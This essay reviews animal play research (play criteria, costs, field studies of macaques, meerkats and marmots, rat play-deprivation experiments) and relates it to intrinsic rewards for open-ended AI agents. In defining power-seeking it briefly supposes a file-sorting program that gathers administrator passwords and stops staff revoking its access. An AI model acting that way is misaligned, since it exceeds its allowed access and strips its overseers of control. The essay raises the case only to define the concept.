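# What animal play suggests about intrinsic drives in open-ended learning agents

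## Play, intrinsic drives and open-ended agents: the terms

Most people have seen young mammals play, as when puppies chase each other, kittens bat at string or lambs leap about a field. A playing animal burns energy, risks injury and is easier prey, as St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues note in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (2025), a review of play in captive animals. Play meets no immediate need for food, a mate or safety, yet young animals play eagerly and repeatedly. Biologists want to know why natural selection preserved this behaviour and what the animal seeks while it plays.

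Some engineers now reward artificial agents for exploring, or for gaining control over their surroundings, even when no task calls for it. Such an agent might come to value capability for its own sake. Capability here means whatever an agent can bring about through skill, knowledge, tools or access. Whether valuing it this way would look more like play or more like a pursuit of power depends partly on what these terms mean, and several have more than one meaning.

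### What counts as play

For a long time researchers identified play by eye, which favoured animals that resemble people. *Play Behavior*, an encyclopedia entry by the neuroscientists Pellis and Pellis, gives the example of young cockroaches, which grapple using the movements of serious fighting, but without its usual outcome and apparently for no further purpose. Biologists did not count this as play, although almost anyone would say that two puppies doing the same thing were playing.

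The ethologist Gordon Burghardt drew up five criteria to make the judgement depend less on sympathy. A behaviour has to meet all five, each in at least one respect. In the version that Burghardt (2010) gives in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, they come to this:

1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which the animal performs it. Some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
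2. The animal does it spontaneously or voluntarily, finds it pleasurable or rewarding, or does it for its own sake. Any one of these is enough.
3. It differs from the serious version of the same behaviour. The animal may leave off the ending, exaggerate or fumble the movements, perform them before the usual age, change their order or aim them at an odd target.
4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigidly fixed form, during at least part of its life.
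5. The animal starts it when it is fed, healthy and free from serious stress, with no strong competing urge such as hunger or fear. Mild stress, including boredom, may encourage it.

Wrestling between young rats qualifies as play. In the bout that Pellis and Pellis describe, one rat comes up behind another and pounces at the nape of its neck. Before contact, the second rat twists to face its attacker, which keeps pushing forward and topples it onto its side. The defender rolls onto its back, and the attacker stands over it, holding it down and still reaching for the nape. The defender lunges at the attacker's nape and fails to reach it, squirms until it can push the attacker off, then gets up and attacks in turn. *Partner Choice and Context‐Dependent Sex Differences in Rat Rough‐and‐Tumble Play* reports that a rat that does reach the nape nuzzles it gently with its snout.

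Neither rat wins food or territory this way, which satisfies the first criterion. Adults contact the nape before mating, so the juveniles are performing part of an adult behaviour early, which satisfies the third. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022), in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, add two features that distinguish play fighting from serious fighting. It is highly pleasurable, which satisfies the second criterion, and the rat with the upper hand may give it up so that the roles reverse. Biologists call it self-handicapping when a player surrenders an advantage or puts itself in an awkward position. Young rats wrestle often between weaning and sexual maturity, with enough variation from bout to bout to meet the fourth criterion, and a well-fed pair in a quiet cage meets the fifth.

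A zoo tiger that paces the same worn track along the edge of its enclosure meets some of the criteria for play, but not all. The example is from *Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours*, a review of such behaviour in captive animals (Mason and Kitchenham, 2025). Pacing has no obvious use, so it meets the first criterion. Nobody makes the tiger walk, so it arguably meets the second. It may even meet the third, because some abnormal repetitive behaviours begin as incomplete versions of an action the animal cannot carry out. It fails the fourth, because the route is rigid, and the fifth. Mason and Kitchenham trace these behaviours to frustration, to brain changes caused by poor housing, and to lasting negative moods, though they allow that the behaviour may bring the animal partial relief. An observer who looked only for useless activity that an animal keeps up unprompted would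 put the tiger and the rats in the same class.

Pellis and Pellis point to two weaknesses in the criteria. Adults in some species use play for immediate benefits, which makes "not fully functional" a matter of degree. Play can also reduce stress, so an observer has to decide how much stress is too much. The remedy for both is to know the species well.

The second criterion has a different weakness, because an animal can satisfy it just by starting the behaviour spontaneously. Burghardt deliberately leaves pleasure out of his one-sentence summary because it is hard to establish in a turtle or a fish. St John Wallis and colleagues adopt a stronger wording, which describes play as "self-rewarding". Under either wording, correctly classifying a behaviour as play does not show that the animal wants it for its own sake, which has to be tested by experiment.

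Animal play comes in three main types. In locomotor play an animal runs, leaps, twists or swings, often alone. In object play it carries, drops, shakes or bites a thing. In social play it chases and wrestles with others. All three can happen at once, as when two dogs race after a stick and then play tug-of-war with it. The labels depend more on the target than on the movements, so a cat's pounce counts as object play if it lands on a ball and as social play if it lands on a littermate. Pellis and Pellis argue that the types evolved separately, and they stress that researchers know the brain circuits of only one form reasonably well, the social play of laboratory rats. Findings about wrestling in rats may therefore not apply to other forms of play, such as leaping in lambs.

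### Why play evolved and what the player wants

Biologists distinguish proximate from evolutionary explanations, and *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) illustrates the difference with fever. A proximate explanation describes the mechanisms that detect the relevant cues and raise body temperature, and how those mechanisms develop in the individual. An evolutionary explanation describes the advantage that the capacity for fever gives and the history of those mechanisms. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. For play, what the animal wants while playing is a proximate question, and why selection favoured playful animals, or at least did not eliminate them, is an evolutionary one.

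Writers on play have often confused its evolutionary function with an animal's motive for playing. Karl Groos argued in 1898 that young animals play to perfect the instincts they will need as adults. Burghardt writes that many who followed him treated the fun as unimportant. Whether or not the practice theory correctly explains why play evolved, it leaves open what motivates a kitten to play with a ball of wool, and the kitten may well play because it is fun.

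Play may also have no function. Burghardt sorts it into three levels. Primary-process play comes from boredom, spare energy or immature behaviour, and may have no lasting effect. Secondary-process play keeps an animal in condition, as exercise does. Tertiary-process play may be crucial to developing skills and abilities. An animal could be equally keen to play at every level, so its keenness is poor evidence that the play is useful.

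An intrinsic drive is a motivation to do or have something for its own sake. Something has instrumental value when it helps to get something else. We can test whether a motivation is intrinsic by removing that other thing and seeing whether the behavior continues. For example, a rat that wrestled only because wrestling opened a food hatch would eventually stop if the hatch stayed shut.

A behaviour can be instrumental in evolutionary terms and still be intrinsically motivated. Mating is a clear example, since it passes on an animal's genes but animals seek it without any notion of offspring. Play may work in the same way. St John Wallis and colleagues report the hypothesis that positive emotion rewards juveniles for playing now because the benefits to survival and reproduction typically come later. A young rat cannot work out that wrestling this week will help it months from now, but it doesn't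 need to if wrestling feels good.

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), who work in robotics and machine learning, propose a reason why evolution would produce both extrinsic and intrinsic drives. In their account, extrinsic motivations such as hunger monitor the state of the body and lead an animal to resources that help it directly. Intrinsic motivations monitor what the brain is learning and lead the animal to knowledge and skills that raise its fitness only later.

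"The animal wants to play" is easily confused with "the animal wants to be capable". A young rat might want the wrestling itself, in which case it could go on at the same level for weeks. It might instead want to experience getting better, and then it should lose interest once it stops improving and look for something harder. Or it might want to remain able to pin its littermates, which would give it a reason to protect that ability even when it had no use for it. While the rat is still learning, its behavior looks much the same in all three cases.

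### Exploring and playing

The psychologist Corinne Hutt drew a related distinction, between investigating an object and playing with it, in a 1966 study of curiosity in nursery-school children, which Bruner, Jolly and Sylva (1976) reprinted in their anthology *Play*. Hutt put a new object, a red metal box on brass legs, in a familiar room. A lever on top of the box could ring a bell, sound a buzzer and turn a set of counters. At first a child would investigate the box, looking intent and keeping eyes and hands on the same part of it. Later the child relaxed and used the box in games, such as running round the room with a toy truck and ringing the bell on every pass, or using the box as a seat or a bridge.

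Hutt described the change from exploration to play as a shift from asking "what does this object do?" to asking "what can I do with this object?". Exploration is guided by the object and declines as the child learns its properties, whereas play is guided by the child's own actions and any learning is incidental. Play can even interfere with learning, as it did for one boy who started his game early and never found the buzzer. A child who chanced on a new property during a game would go back to investigating. Hutt conceded that exploration and play are hard to tell apart in infants, for whom nearly everything is new.

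In later work Hutt named the two kinds of behaviour epistemic (concerned with knowledge) and ludic (playful). Rennie and McClafferty (1997) summarise that scheme in *Young Children's Interaction with Science Exhibits*. Hutt classed deliberately learning a skill, such as throwing a hoop, as epistemic rather than ludic.

The two questions correspond to two families of reward that researchers give to artificial agents. The first corresponds to exploration bonuses, which are extra reward for reaching what is new, surprising or learnable. The second corresponds to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what it will observe or what state it will end up in. The fit is loose, since an agent can gain control over its surroundings without doing anything that Burghardt would classify as play, and skill practice doesn't belong clearly to either family. But the two rewards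 may lead to different behavior once an agent has nothing more to learn about, say, how a lock works. An exploration bonus would then stop rewarding the agent for investigating the lock, while empowerment could still reward it for being able to open it.

### Artificial agents, rewards and power

An artificial agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. Often the policy gives a probability for each available action instead of a single choice.

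In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's behaviour during training, and a training procedure uses the scores to develop the policy. Suppose the agent steers a simulated robot through a maze and earns a point for reaching the exit. Its first moves are close to random. Occasionally it reaches the exit by chance, and the procedure adjusts the policy to make the moves that led there more likely. After enough attempts, the robot heads straight for the exit.

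This works badly when the exit is so far away that random moves never reach it, because the agent then gets no reward to learn from. One remedy is to add a reward that does not depend on the exit. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic motivations, and Sigaud and colleagues distinguish classes of them related to prediction, novelty and competence. The phrase comes from psychology, where it refers to a motivation the animal has. In machine learning it often means only that the reward comes from the agent's own learning rather than from the task. Designers usually add such a reward for its effects, much as play may have spread because it helped animals pass on their genes. The reward function does not settle what the trained agent then pursues, or whether it pursues anything for its own sake.

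Informally, an open-ended learning agent keeps acquiring new skills or goals without a fixed final task. Sigaud and colleagues found little agreement on the term and based their definition on novelty. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any given moment, it will still produce something new to that observer. An agent is open-ended when its goals come from such a process. The definition admits trivial cases unless the observer is demanding. For example, an agent that learns to count to ever higher numbers always has a new goal, but few people would be impressed. The paper acknowledges that verifying that an agent is open-ended would require watching it forever.

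The goals can come from outside the agent or from within. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it generates its goals entirely by itself. They point out that such an agent is not necessarily open-ended, since it might keep drawing on the same small stock of goals. Burghardt, in his second criterion, uses "autotelic" to describe an activity that the animal does for its own sake, whereas an agent that is autotelic in Sigaud and colleagues' sense may still pursue every goal for the sake of a reward.

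Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping control over resources and options beyond what the task calls for, especially at others' expense. A program that sorts a company's files needs permission to move them. If it also collects administrator passwords and stops the staff from revoking its access, it is seeking power. This is true whether it collects the passwords for instrumental reasons, because they are useful for many jobs, or has an intrinsic drive to hold them. A program that learns to sort files faster becomes more capable, but it isn't seeking power, because it takes nothing from anyone.

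## Field studies of which animals play, what it costs and who benefits

Most mammals play when they are young, and play is scattered across other animal groups. Lee (2015), in *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, lists ants, crabs, turtles, fish, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) as animals that play in some form. Some species within such groups apparently never play. A comparison of birds, *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass*, included 35 species that play and 42 that do not.

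Playful bird species live about twice as long as others, 35 years on average against 17, and the difference comes almost entirely from species that play with one another. This doesn't show that play lengthens life, because related species tend to be alike in both lifespan and playfulness, so a few long-lived, playful families such as parrots could produce much of the gap.

Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024), in *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, write that most vertebrates and some invertebrates play, and reason that anything so common and so costly probably has a use. Pellis, Burghardt, Palagi and Mangel (2015), in *Modeling play*, start instead from the observation that play is relatively rare in the animal kingdom as a whole. Both statements can be true because vertebrates are a small share of animal species.

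The rarity of play suggests that it evolved more than once. Octopuses and dogs both play, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago, and most of the branches between them contain no animals known to play. If that ancestor played, nearly all its descendants must have lost the behavior. Separate origins in a few lineages would require far fewer changes, and Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues accept that explanation.

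A behaviour that began several times need not have begun for the same reason each time, or for any reason. Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues suggest that some forms of play, especially the earliest, had no function and that particular lineages later put them to use. Feathers have a similar history. Dinosaurs had them long before any dinosaur flew, so flight cannot explain why feathers first appeared, though it explains much about modern birds' wings. If wrestling makes today's monkeys better fighters, it doesn't follow that their ancestors began wrestling for that reason, and it doesn't explain why octopuses play. The four biologists therefore object to general claims about "the adaptive value of play".

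### Practice, spare energy or side effect

Groos's idea that play is practice for adult life is still perhaps the most common explanation of play. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) describes how later writers kept the idea but changed what the animal practises. In one version, "training for the unexpected", the animal seeks out situations in which it loses control, and learns to recover from surprises physically and emotionally. In others, it practises social skills. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020) describes a physical version, in which play at the right age helps muscle fibres specialise and nerve cells connect in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement.

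The content of play fits the practice hypothesis well. The zoologist Lynda Sharpe, who studied meerkats in the Kalahari for eight years, notes in *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007) that lion cubs stalk and pounce while antelope fawns gallop and leap. Kunz and colleagues add that young males tend to play rough more than young females, and that species which habitually use tools, such as chimpanzees, play with objects more or in more sophisticated ways.

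But play could look the same if it were a useless side effect. A lion cub inherits the nervous system of an animal that stalks. If parts of that system start working before the cub needs them, the cub will stalk things whether or not it learns anything from stalking.

Burghardt's surplus resource theory links play in young animals to having resources to spare. Young mammals get a reliable supply of energy from their mother's milk, and Burghardt suggests that this is why play is so widespread among them. A lizard that hatches alone, by contrast, has to feed itself from the start. Mallpress and Špinka mention that play seems more frequent in domestic and captive animals than in wild ones, which also fits the theory.

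Spare energy mainly explains where play can start. It leaves open whether play later becomes useful, so Groos and Burghardt could both be right about the same species. Field data can contradict the stricter claim that play uses only the energy left over after growth and upkeep.

By-product accounts hold that play has no use of its own and is a side effect of selection for something else, such as fighting movements that mature early or a general readiness to be active. Since play probably evolved several times, this could be true of some species but not others.

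Measuring how much play harms animals helps to tell whether it is useful or only a side effect. A harmless side effect can last indefinitely. But if play gets animals killed or stunts their growth, individuals that play less should leave more offspring, and play should become rarer. It would survive only if it brought some benefit, or if selection could not remove it without damaging something more important.

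### What play costs

Robert Harcourt recorded attacks by South American sea lions on young South American fur seals and published the counts in 1991. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, report the totals as 102 attacks and 26 kills, with 85% of the kills (22 of the 26) happening while pups played in tidal pools.

We can't judge how dangerous play is from the percentage alone, because the risk also depends on how much time pups spend playing. If pups in those pools play 85% of the time, a playing pup is no more likely to die than a resting one. If they play only 20% of the time, a playing pup is about 22 times as likely to die in any given minute as a resting one.

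The danger may also come more from where animals play than from the play itself. *Risk exposure trade-offs in the ontogeny of sexual segregation*, a study of Antarctic fur seals, describes a choice between tussock grass, which is fairly safe, and the beach and water, where pups have the best chances to socialise and play. On the beach, fighting males trample pups, females bite pups that aren't their own, and giant petrels and skuas attack them. A pup that goes there to play exposes itself to these dangers in order to play, but pups are also on the beach because their mothers suckle them there.

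Playing animals face smaller hazards too. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi mention cheetah cubs that show signs of pain after play fights, and Lee notes that infant chimpanzees catch infectious diseases from their playmates. But Mallpress and Špinka point out that an animal can often choose a safe time and place to play, whereas it has to forage where the food is. Play could therefore be riskier than resting but safer than the other things a young animal might do.

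Play also takes time and energy. Wild orangutans that are still nursing spend about 15–45% of their time playing alone and 0.5–1.5% playing with others, according to figures that Kunz and colleagues cite. Meerkats spend around 3% of the day play-fighting. Lee gives two older estimates of the energy involved. In kittens, play made up at most 9% of the daily energy budget. A pronghorn fawn that never played and used the saved energy to grow would weigh an estimated 7% more at twelve weeks. Researchers came to regard demands like these as minor.

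A study of wild Assamese macaques in Thailand suggested that play has a much larger downside. In *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) recorded young monkeys' locomotor play and the food available in the forest, and measured each monkey's growth from photographs. Monkeys that played more grew more slowly. Differences in play accounted statistically for up to half of the variation in growth, even when food was moderately short. Lee puts the slowdown at 30%. Males played more than females and grew less, and the resulting size differences lasted until the age at which females mature.

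This result is a correlation, because nobody assigned the monkeys to play more or less. Food supply is the most obvious source of error, but it would have produced the opposite pattern, since well-fed monkeys should both play more and grow faster. Berghänel and colleagues, who measured the food supply separately, found that monkeys that played more grew more slowly. Some inborn difference could still be responsible. For example, restless monkeys might burn more energy all day, even when they aren't playing.

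If play does slow growth, the strict version of the surplus theory is wrong for this species, as Berghänel and colleagues conclude. Lee adds that the young macaques kept playing in seasons with less food. In its press release on the study, carried by Innovations Report as *A childhood dilemma*, the German Primate Center warns that playful monkeys risk maturing later and having fewer offspring. Those effects would matter more for natural selection than small size, but they are a projection from the monkeys' slower growth.

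Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, first found that pups which gained more weight over six weeks also played more. To test whether food affects play, the team then gave extra food to wild pups, adolescents and adults for 48 weeks. The animals given extra food played more than twice as much as controls. Because the researchers chose which animals to feed, this difference is evidence of an effect of food on play that the correlation alone could not provide.

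A meerkat with extra food might play more because it has more energy, or because it spends less time digging for food. Sharpe and colleagues showed that energy was part of the reason. They also found that a pup's weight gain on a given day did not predict how much it played afterwards. Play seems to be more closely related to an animal's condition over weeks than to its last meal.

The experiment shows that a shortage of energy limits play. It doesn't show that play slows a meerkat's growth, since nobody made meerkats play more on the same diet. Sharpe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that play must be adaptive, because it could greatly reduce a youngster's later reproduction. Pups that outgrow their siblings become better foragers and are more likely to become dominant and breed. But this effect of play on reproduction is unproven, and even proof of it would establish only that play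 brings some benefit, without identifying which.

Like the meerkats, howler monkeys and squirrel monkeys play together more when food is plentiful, and dairy calves stop playing while they are being weaned. Harvard Gazette's *Importance of play for young chimpanzees and their mothers* describes ten years of observations in Uganda. When food was scarce, adult chimpanzees stopped playing with one another, but mothers went on tickling and chasing their young. Spare energy evidently makes play more frequent in many animals, but the macaques and the chimpanzee mothers suggest that animals can also play when they have no energy to spare.

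Young macaques' urge to play is strong enough that they keep playing while their growth suffers, so we can't put their play down to idleness. We can't tell from watching them in the forest whether they want the leaping itself or something it brings them.

### Whether playful animals do better

A healthy, well-fed young animal has energy to play and is also more likely to survive, grow strong and win fights. Play and success can therefore be correlated even if play doesn't contribute to success.

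*Movement patterns and activity levels are shaped by the neonatal environment* reports that Antarctic fur seal pups that died had tended to be much less active than the others. Five had starved and six had been killed by predators, which may well find weak pups easier to catch. The researchers suggest that poor condition may have made the pups inactive. If they had recorded play instead of general activity, the result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that play keeps pups alive.

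Differences in opportunity can mislead in a similar way. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi cite work on Galápagos fur seals in which pups play-fought more the longer they were apart from their mothers. A pup whose mother makes long fishing trips has more time for play, but its mother also feeds and protects it differently, and any of these differences could affect how the pup turns out.

Survival data are the closest evidence we have to what natural selection acts on. Fagen and Fagen followed brown bears between 1985 and 1994. *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal* reports their finding that cubs that played more in their first summer had better first-year survival. Lee also cites the Fagens, but describes the bears as black bears, and reports that more playful elephants survive better too.

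A fat cub with an attentive mother has more energy for play and a better chance of living through the winter. We need to know whether playful cubs still survive better than less playful cubs with equal body condition, maternal care and food. Even if they do, it would remain unclear how play led to survival, as Mallpress and Špinka say of long-term studies like this one. Play might help a cub escape danger more nimbly, cope with stress or get on with its siblings.

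The macaques provide a link of that kind, since infants that played more mastered motor skills at a younger age. According to Innovations Report, the relevant play was intense play before the infant had acquired the skill, which makes it less likely that monkeys played more because they were already agile. Good health is not a convincing explanation either, because monkeys in better condition should also have been ahead in growth, and the playful ones were behind.

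This is the best field evidence for the practice hypothesis among the cases here. Lee credits the study with establishing that play causes skill development, but that claim is too strong for an observational study. An infant whose nervous system matures early might leap about more and also master each skill sooner. Earlier mastery also doesn't imply greater mastery, since a slower monkey may have caught up by adulthood.

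Chimpanzees show a similar pattern over a wider range of behaviour. *The relationship between social play and developmental milestones in wild chimpanzees* (2017) used 33 years of records from Gombe National Park in Tanzania. Infants that spent a larger share of their time in social play were younger when they first rode on their mothers' backs, travelled on their own, spent time away from their mothers, groomed chimpanzees outside their mother's family, and attempted to mate.

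The chimpanzee results are harder to interpret than those for the macaques. An infant that moves about independently can reach more playmates, so early independence may lead to play as much as the reverse. An infant's chances to play also depend on its mother. Kunz and colleagues cite evidence that chimpanzee mothers give sons more opportunities to play than daughters, and a mother who spends her days among other chimpanzees gives her infant more chances both to play and to groom outsiders. The milestones are also only indirectly linked to survival or reproduction, and a chimpanzee that rides on its mother's back a few weeks early may gain nothing by it.

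Researchers watched yellow-bellied marmots, which are large ground squirrels, near the Rocky Mountain Biological Laboratory in Colorado and recorded more than 27,000 social interactions, according to The Scientist's *Behavior Brief*. They ranked juveniles and yearlings by who won in play, rather than by how much each animal played. Weller and colleagues report that this ranking correlated with the animals' later dominance ranks, which the team calculated from hostile encounters.

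A marmot that is big and strong for its age will tend to win play fights, and if it stays big and strong it will win serious ones later, with or without any training. So this result doesn't show that play trains marmots to dominate. The marmot team proposes that play helps to establish the dominance hierarchy, so that young marmots find out who can beat whom before they fight in earnest. That would benefit them without requiring any marmot to become a better fighter.

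Weller and colleagues counted play fights among piglets before weaning, and at eight weeks they staged contests between unfamiliar pigs. They compared 19 pairs in which both pigs had played a lot, averaging about 41 play fights over the sampled periods, with 19 pairs in which both had played little, averaging about 13. The contests between playful pigs fitted a rule under which each pig fights until it reaches its own limit, regardless of the other's strength. This rule is simpler than the team expected, since they had predicted that playful pigs would be better at sizing up an opponent. The contests between less playful pigs fitted neither this rule nor one based on sizing up the opponent.

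Weller and colleagues suggest that play had taught the pigs their own strength. They offered this interpretation after the prediction had failed, and the pigs' playfulness varied naturally, so it needs a further test. In an earlier pig study that they cite, females that had play-fought more before weaning won more of their later contests, while males that had play-fought more won fewer.

### The meerkats that gained nothing

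After the feeding experiment, Sharpe looked for a benefit that would justify the energy spent on play. Meerkats seemed ideal for this. They live in groups of up to fifty, take turns guarding and babysitting, and survive better in larger groups, so anything that helped them get along should be valuable. A few dominant animals also do most of the breeding, so winning fights matters a lot.

Sharpe picked eight litters, each from a different group, and followed all 45 pups through their lives. Wrestling meerkats are hard to tell apart, so each morning Sharpe crawled among them and drew coloured rings on their tails, which were often the only part visible during play. Pups varied widely in how much they played. In one litter, a pup called Mimi played twice as much as two of her littermates, Bandit and Elf.

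Sharpe measured aggression in pups aged four to ten weeks, when they fight fiercely for a place beside an adult that hands out food. She followed one pup at a time and noted what happened whenever another came within a metre. Frequent players attacked others as often as pups that played less. Favourite playmates fought each other as much as pairs that rarely played together, and two pups that had played within the previous ten minutes were no gentler than two that had not.

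Sharpe also found no evidence that play strengthened bonds between meerkats. She counted how often each animal fed new pups, babysat, stood guard and cleared out burrows. More playful meerkats did no more of this work and did not stay longer in the group. Frequent playmates did not groom each other more than they groomed others. Young adults who left to start their own groups had played no more with the companions they left with than with comparable animals they left behind.

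The results on fighting bear most directly on the practice hypothesis. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, compared meerkats that had fought their way to the dominant breeding position with the littermates they had defeated. The winners had played no more often as youngsters than the losers, and were no more successful at play. Play fighting did not improve later fighting skill either.

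Comparing littermates avoids some of the problems in the other field studies, because littermates are the same age and grow up in the same group, fed by the same adults. They can still differ in size and health, but those differences should have made play look beneficial even if it wasn't, since the strongest pups should have played most and won most. Sharpe still found no association between playing and winning.

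The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. A study of 45 pups can detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one, especially since few meerkats ever win a dominant position. Play might also make a pup a more skilful fighter but a smaller one, so that it wins as often as it would have otherwise. The separate finding on fighting skill counts against this, but it may not be precise enough to exclude it.

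All the pups played, so Sharpe could only compare those that played more with those that played less. If a little play is enough to teach a meerkat what it needs, pups that play twice as much will show no advantage, even if the first few bouts were essential. Comparing some play with none would require keeping young animals from playing. Sharpe considered this impossible in the wild, and thought that even in captivity it would disrupt the animals' lives too much for anyone to interpret the results.

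### How far a null result reaches

Sharpe drew the sweeping conclusion from the meerkats that play probably can't reduce aggression, strengthen bonds or improve fighting, and that other mammals are unlikely to use it for those purposes either. Sharpe reasoned that meerkats stood to gain so much from these effects that they would surely use play to get them if it worked, but they don't. Sharpe thought play's most likely function was to promote growth of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, but based this on research in rats and general features of play, not on measurements in meerkats.

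The argument assumes that play is much the same in all mammals. If Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues are right that different lineages have transformed play in different ways, a use that never developed in mongooses may well have developed in monkeys or rodents. Meerkats may also have had less to gain from play-fighting as practice than they seemed to, because their pups get plenty of experience of real fighting over food from the age of four weeks. A young animal that hardly ever fights seriously before adulthood could depend much more on play.

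The meerkat results are strong evidence against the claim that play fighting improves fighting or reduces aggression wherever it occurs. They are weaker evidence against either benefit in any one other species, especially one that is distantly related to meerkats or lives differently. They do not contradict the macaque findings, because Sharpe did not test whether play helps young animals climb and leap. The pig results are another reason not to generalize, because the same kind of play was associated with opposite outcomes in males and females.

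The findings on marmots and meerkats do seem to conflict. Researchers compared success in play with later dominance in both species, and successful players tended to rank high as adults among the marmots but had no advantage among the meerkats. The difference may lie in how the two species use play. Sharpe found that meerkats do not use it to contest or establish rank, whereas the marmot team thinks that marmots do. If so, early wins would help only marmots gain rank later, because their companions would already have learned to give way to them.

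## Experiments that prevent young animals from playing

Laboratory rats do most of their playing within a few weeks, so researchers can compare some play with none, which Sharpe could not do in meerkats. According to *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* (Achterberg, Biemans and Vanderschuren, 2024), rats start playing at about three weeks of age, when they are weaned, and play most between days 28 and 35. Play declines after puberty begins at around six weeks.

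In a play deprivation experiment, researchers keep some juvenile rats from playing for several weeks, then house them with other rats again. They test the animals as adults and compare them with rats that lived with others throughout. The researchers choose which rats to deprive, so the differences in health and liveliness that confound field studies don't determine a pup's group.

The easiest way to stop a rat from playing is to house it alone. The method's main flaw is that it also deprives the rat of grooming, touch, and the smell and sound of another rat. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* that total isolation is also stressful, and that many earlier researchers kept their rats alone until the adult tests. Any abnormality in those rats might have come from being alone around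 the time of testing rather than from missing play as juveniles.

*Continued post-weaning social isolation is associated with persistent, sex-specific changes in sociability* reports that mice isolated after weaning stayed farther from other mice and, under some conditions, broke off contact sooner. House mice play very little, according to an article on play research in Knowable Magazine, so lack of play is unlikely to have caused these differences.

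### Removing play but not company

Marquardt and colleagues divided a cage in half with a clear plastic sheet containing 98 holes, each 1.5 cm across. The rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other through it, but they couldn't wrestle. They also couldn't groom each other properly, and each had only half the floor. For comparison, the team kept other rats completely alone. If rats from both kinds of housing are equally abnormal, a lack of company is probably not the cause.

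Another remedy is to let an otherwise isolated rat play for an hour a day. If this prevents a deficit, lack of play seems to be the cause, but the hour also gives the rat company. A stricter test would give some rats an hour with a partner that doesn't play.

Researchers have also raised juveniles with unplayful cage-mates, so that the juveniles still have full bodily contact. In *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, Bell and colleagues housed each juvenile with one or three siblings, or with one or three adults, whom they considered poor playmates.

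Raising a juvenile rat with an adult changes its play more than it removes it. Pellis, Williams and Pellis found that juveniles play as much with an adult as with another juvenile, but the adult attacks them less and they have fewer bouts of close wrestling. Juveniles raised with adults still lack the prefrontal changes and better executive functions (abilities such as planning and self-control) that rats develop among playful peers. If they play just as much, the benefit must depend on something other than the amount of play, perhaps on having to cope with a partner that fights back.

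Work with different strains of rat suggests the same. In *Quality not quantity*, Ham, Szabo and colleagues (2024) raised Fischer 344 rats with partners from a more playful strain. The Fischer 344 rats had poorer outcomes, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the two strains' styles of play.

### When the reward moves

In a reversal task, a rat learns which of two options is rewarded, and then the experimenters switch the reward to the other. St John Wallis and colleagues cite two studies of rats isolated as juveniles. In one, the rats responded more rigidly after the switch. In the other, they used a simpler strategy, tending to repeat a choice instead of adjusting it to the latest result. An hour of play a day during the isolation partly restored the normal strategy.

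St John Wallis and colleagues interpret the simpler strategy as a sign of poorer flexibility, but the deprived rats in their study completed more reversals than the controls. Rewards were partly random, so even the better option sometimes produced none, and a rat that ignored an occasional failure may have done well with a crude rule. The experiment shows that the deprived rats chose differently, but whether they chose worse depends on the task. Where a single failure is a reliable warning, ignoring one could be harmful.

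The experimenters also examined the rats' medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps an animal suppress inappropriate responses. In the rats deprived of play, nerve cells there received weaker inhibitory signals, which make a cell less likely to fire, but normal excitatory signals, which make it more likely to fire.

The daily hour of play did not prevent this loss. St John Wallis and colleagues suggest that an hour was too little for normal development, or that isolation in general caused the loss. They also note that the rats' choices partly recovered while the inhibitory signals did not, so the weak signals can't fully explain the behaviour.

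Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga (2023), in *Social play behavior shapes the development of prefrontal inhibition*, found that inhibition in the medial prefrontal cortex was already reduced during play deprivation, but inhibition in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex was reduced only afterwards. Researchers who examined the brain only on the day the deprivation ended would therefore miss part of the effect.

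Prefrontal differences also appear among rats that were not prevented from playing. *Early-age social play influences rat cognition* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a study by Ham, Iwaniuk and Pellis of rats that grew up in large groups with plenty of chances to play. About 20% of them gained nothing from playing and tended to turn play into real aggression. Adults that coped badly with meeting a stranger had larger, bushier nerve cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, possibly because their brains had trimmed fewer branches during development.

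This could mean that good play prunes the brain. But the researchers did not control how the rats played, so it could also mean that rats born with an unusual prefrontal cortex play badly when young and get into fights later. The study does show that ample opportunity to play does not guarantee a socially competent adult.

### Males, females and the perforated barrier

Marquardt and colleagues used 196 rats in all, mostly 10 to 14 per group. They separated the rats from day 26 to day 40 in one experiment, and from day 21 to day 45 in a longer one. Some rats lived behind the barrier, some alone and some in ordinary pairs. Afterwards the separated rats went back to their original partners.

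The clearest effect was on male mating. After the shorter separation, the barrier males mounted a receptive female at a rate about 0.6 standard deviations below that of the controls, and the isolated males at a rate about 1.0 standard deviation below. Since the barrier males had grown up with some company, isolation alone can't explain the lower rates.

After the longer separation, about 40% of the deprived males failed to ejaculate in either of two tests, against one of eight controls. The team compared these rates with the 10% expected from earlier research on male rats, not with its own controls. With so few controls, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Both deprived groups also mounted less often, which is stronger evidence that the longer separation affected mating.

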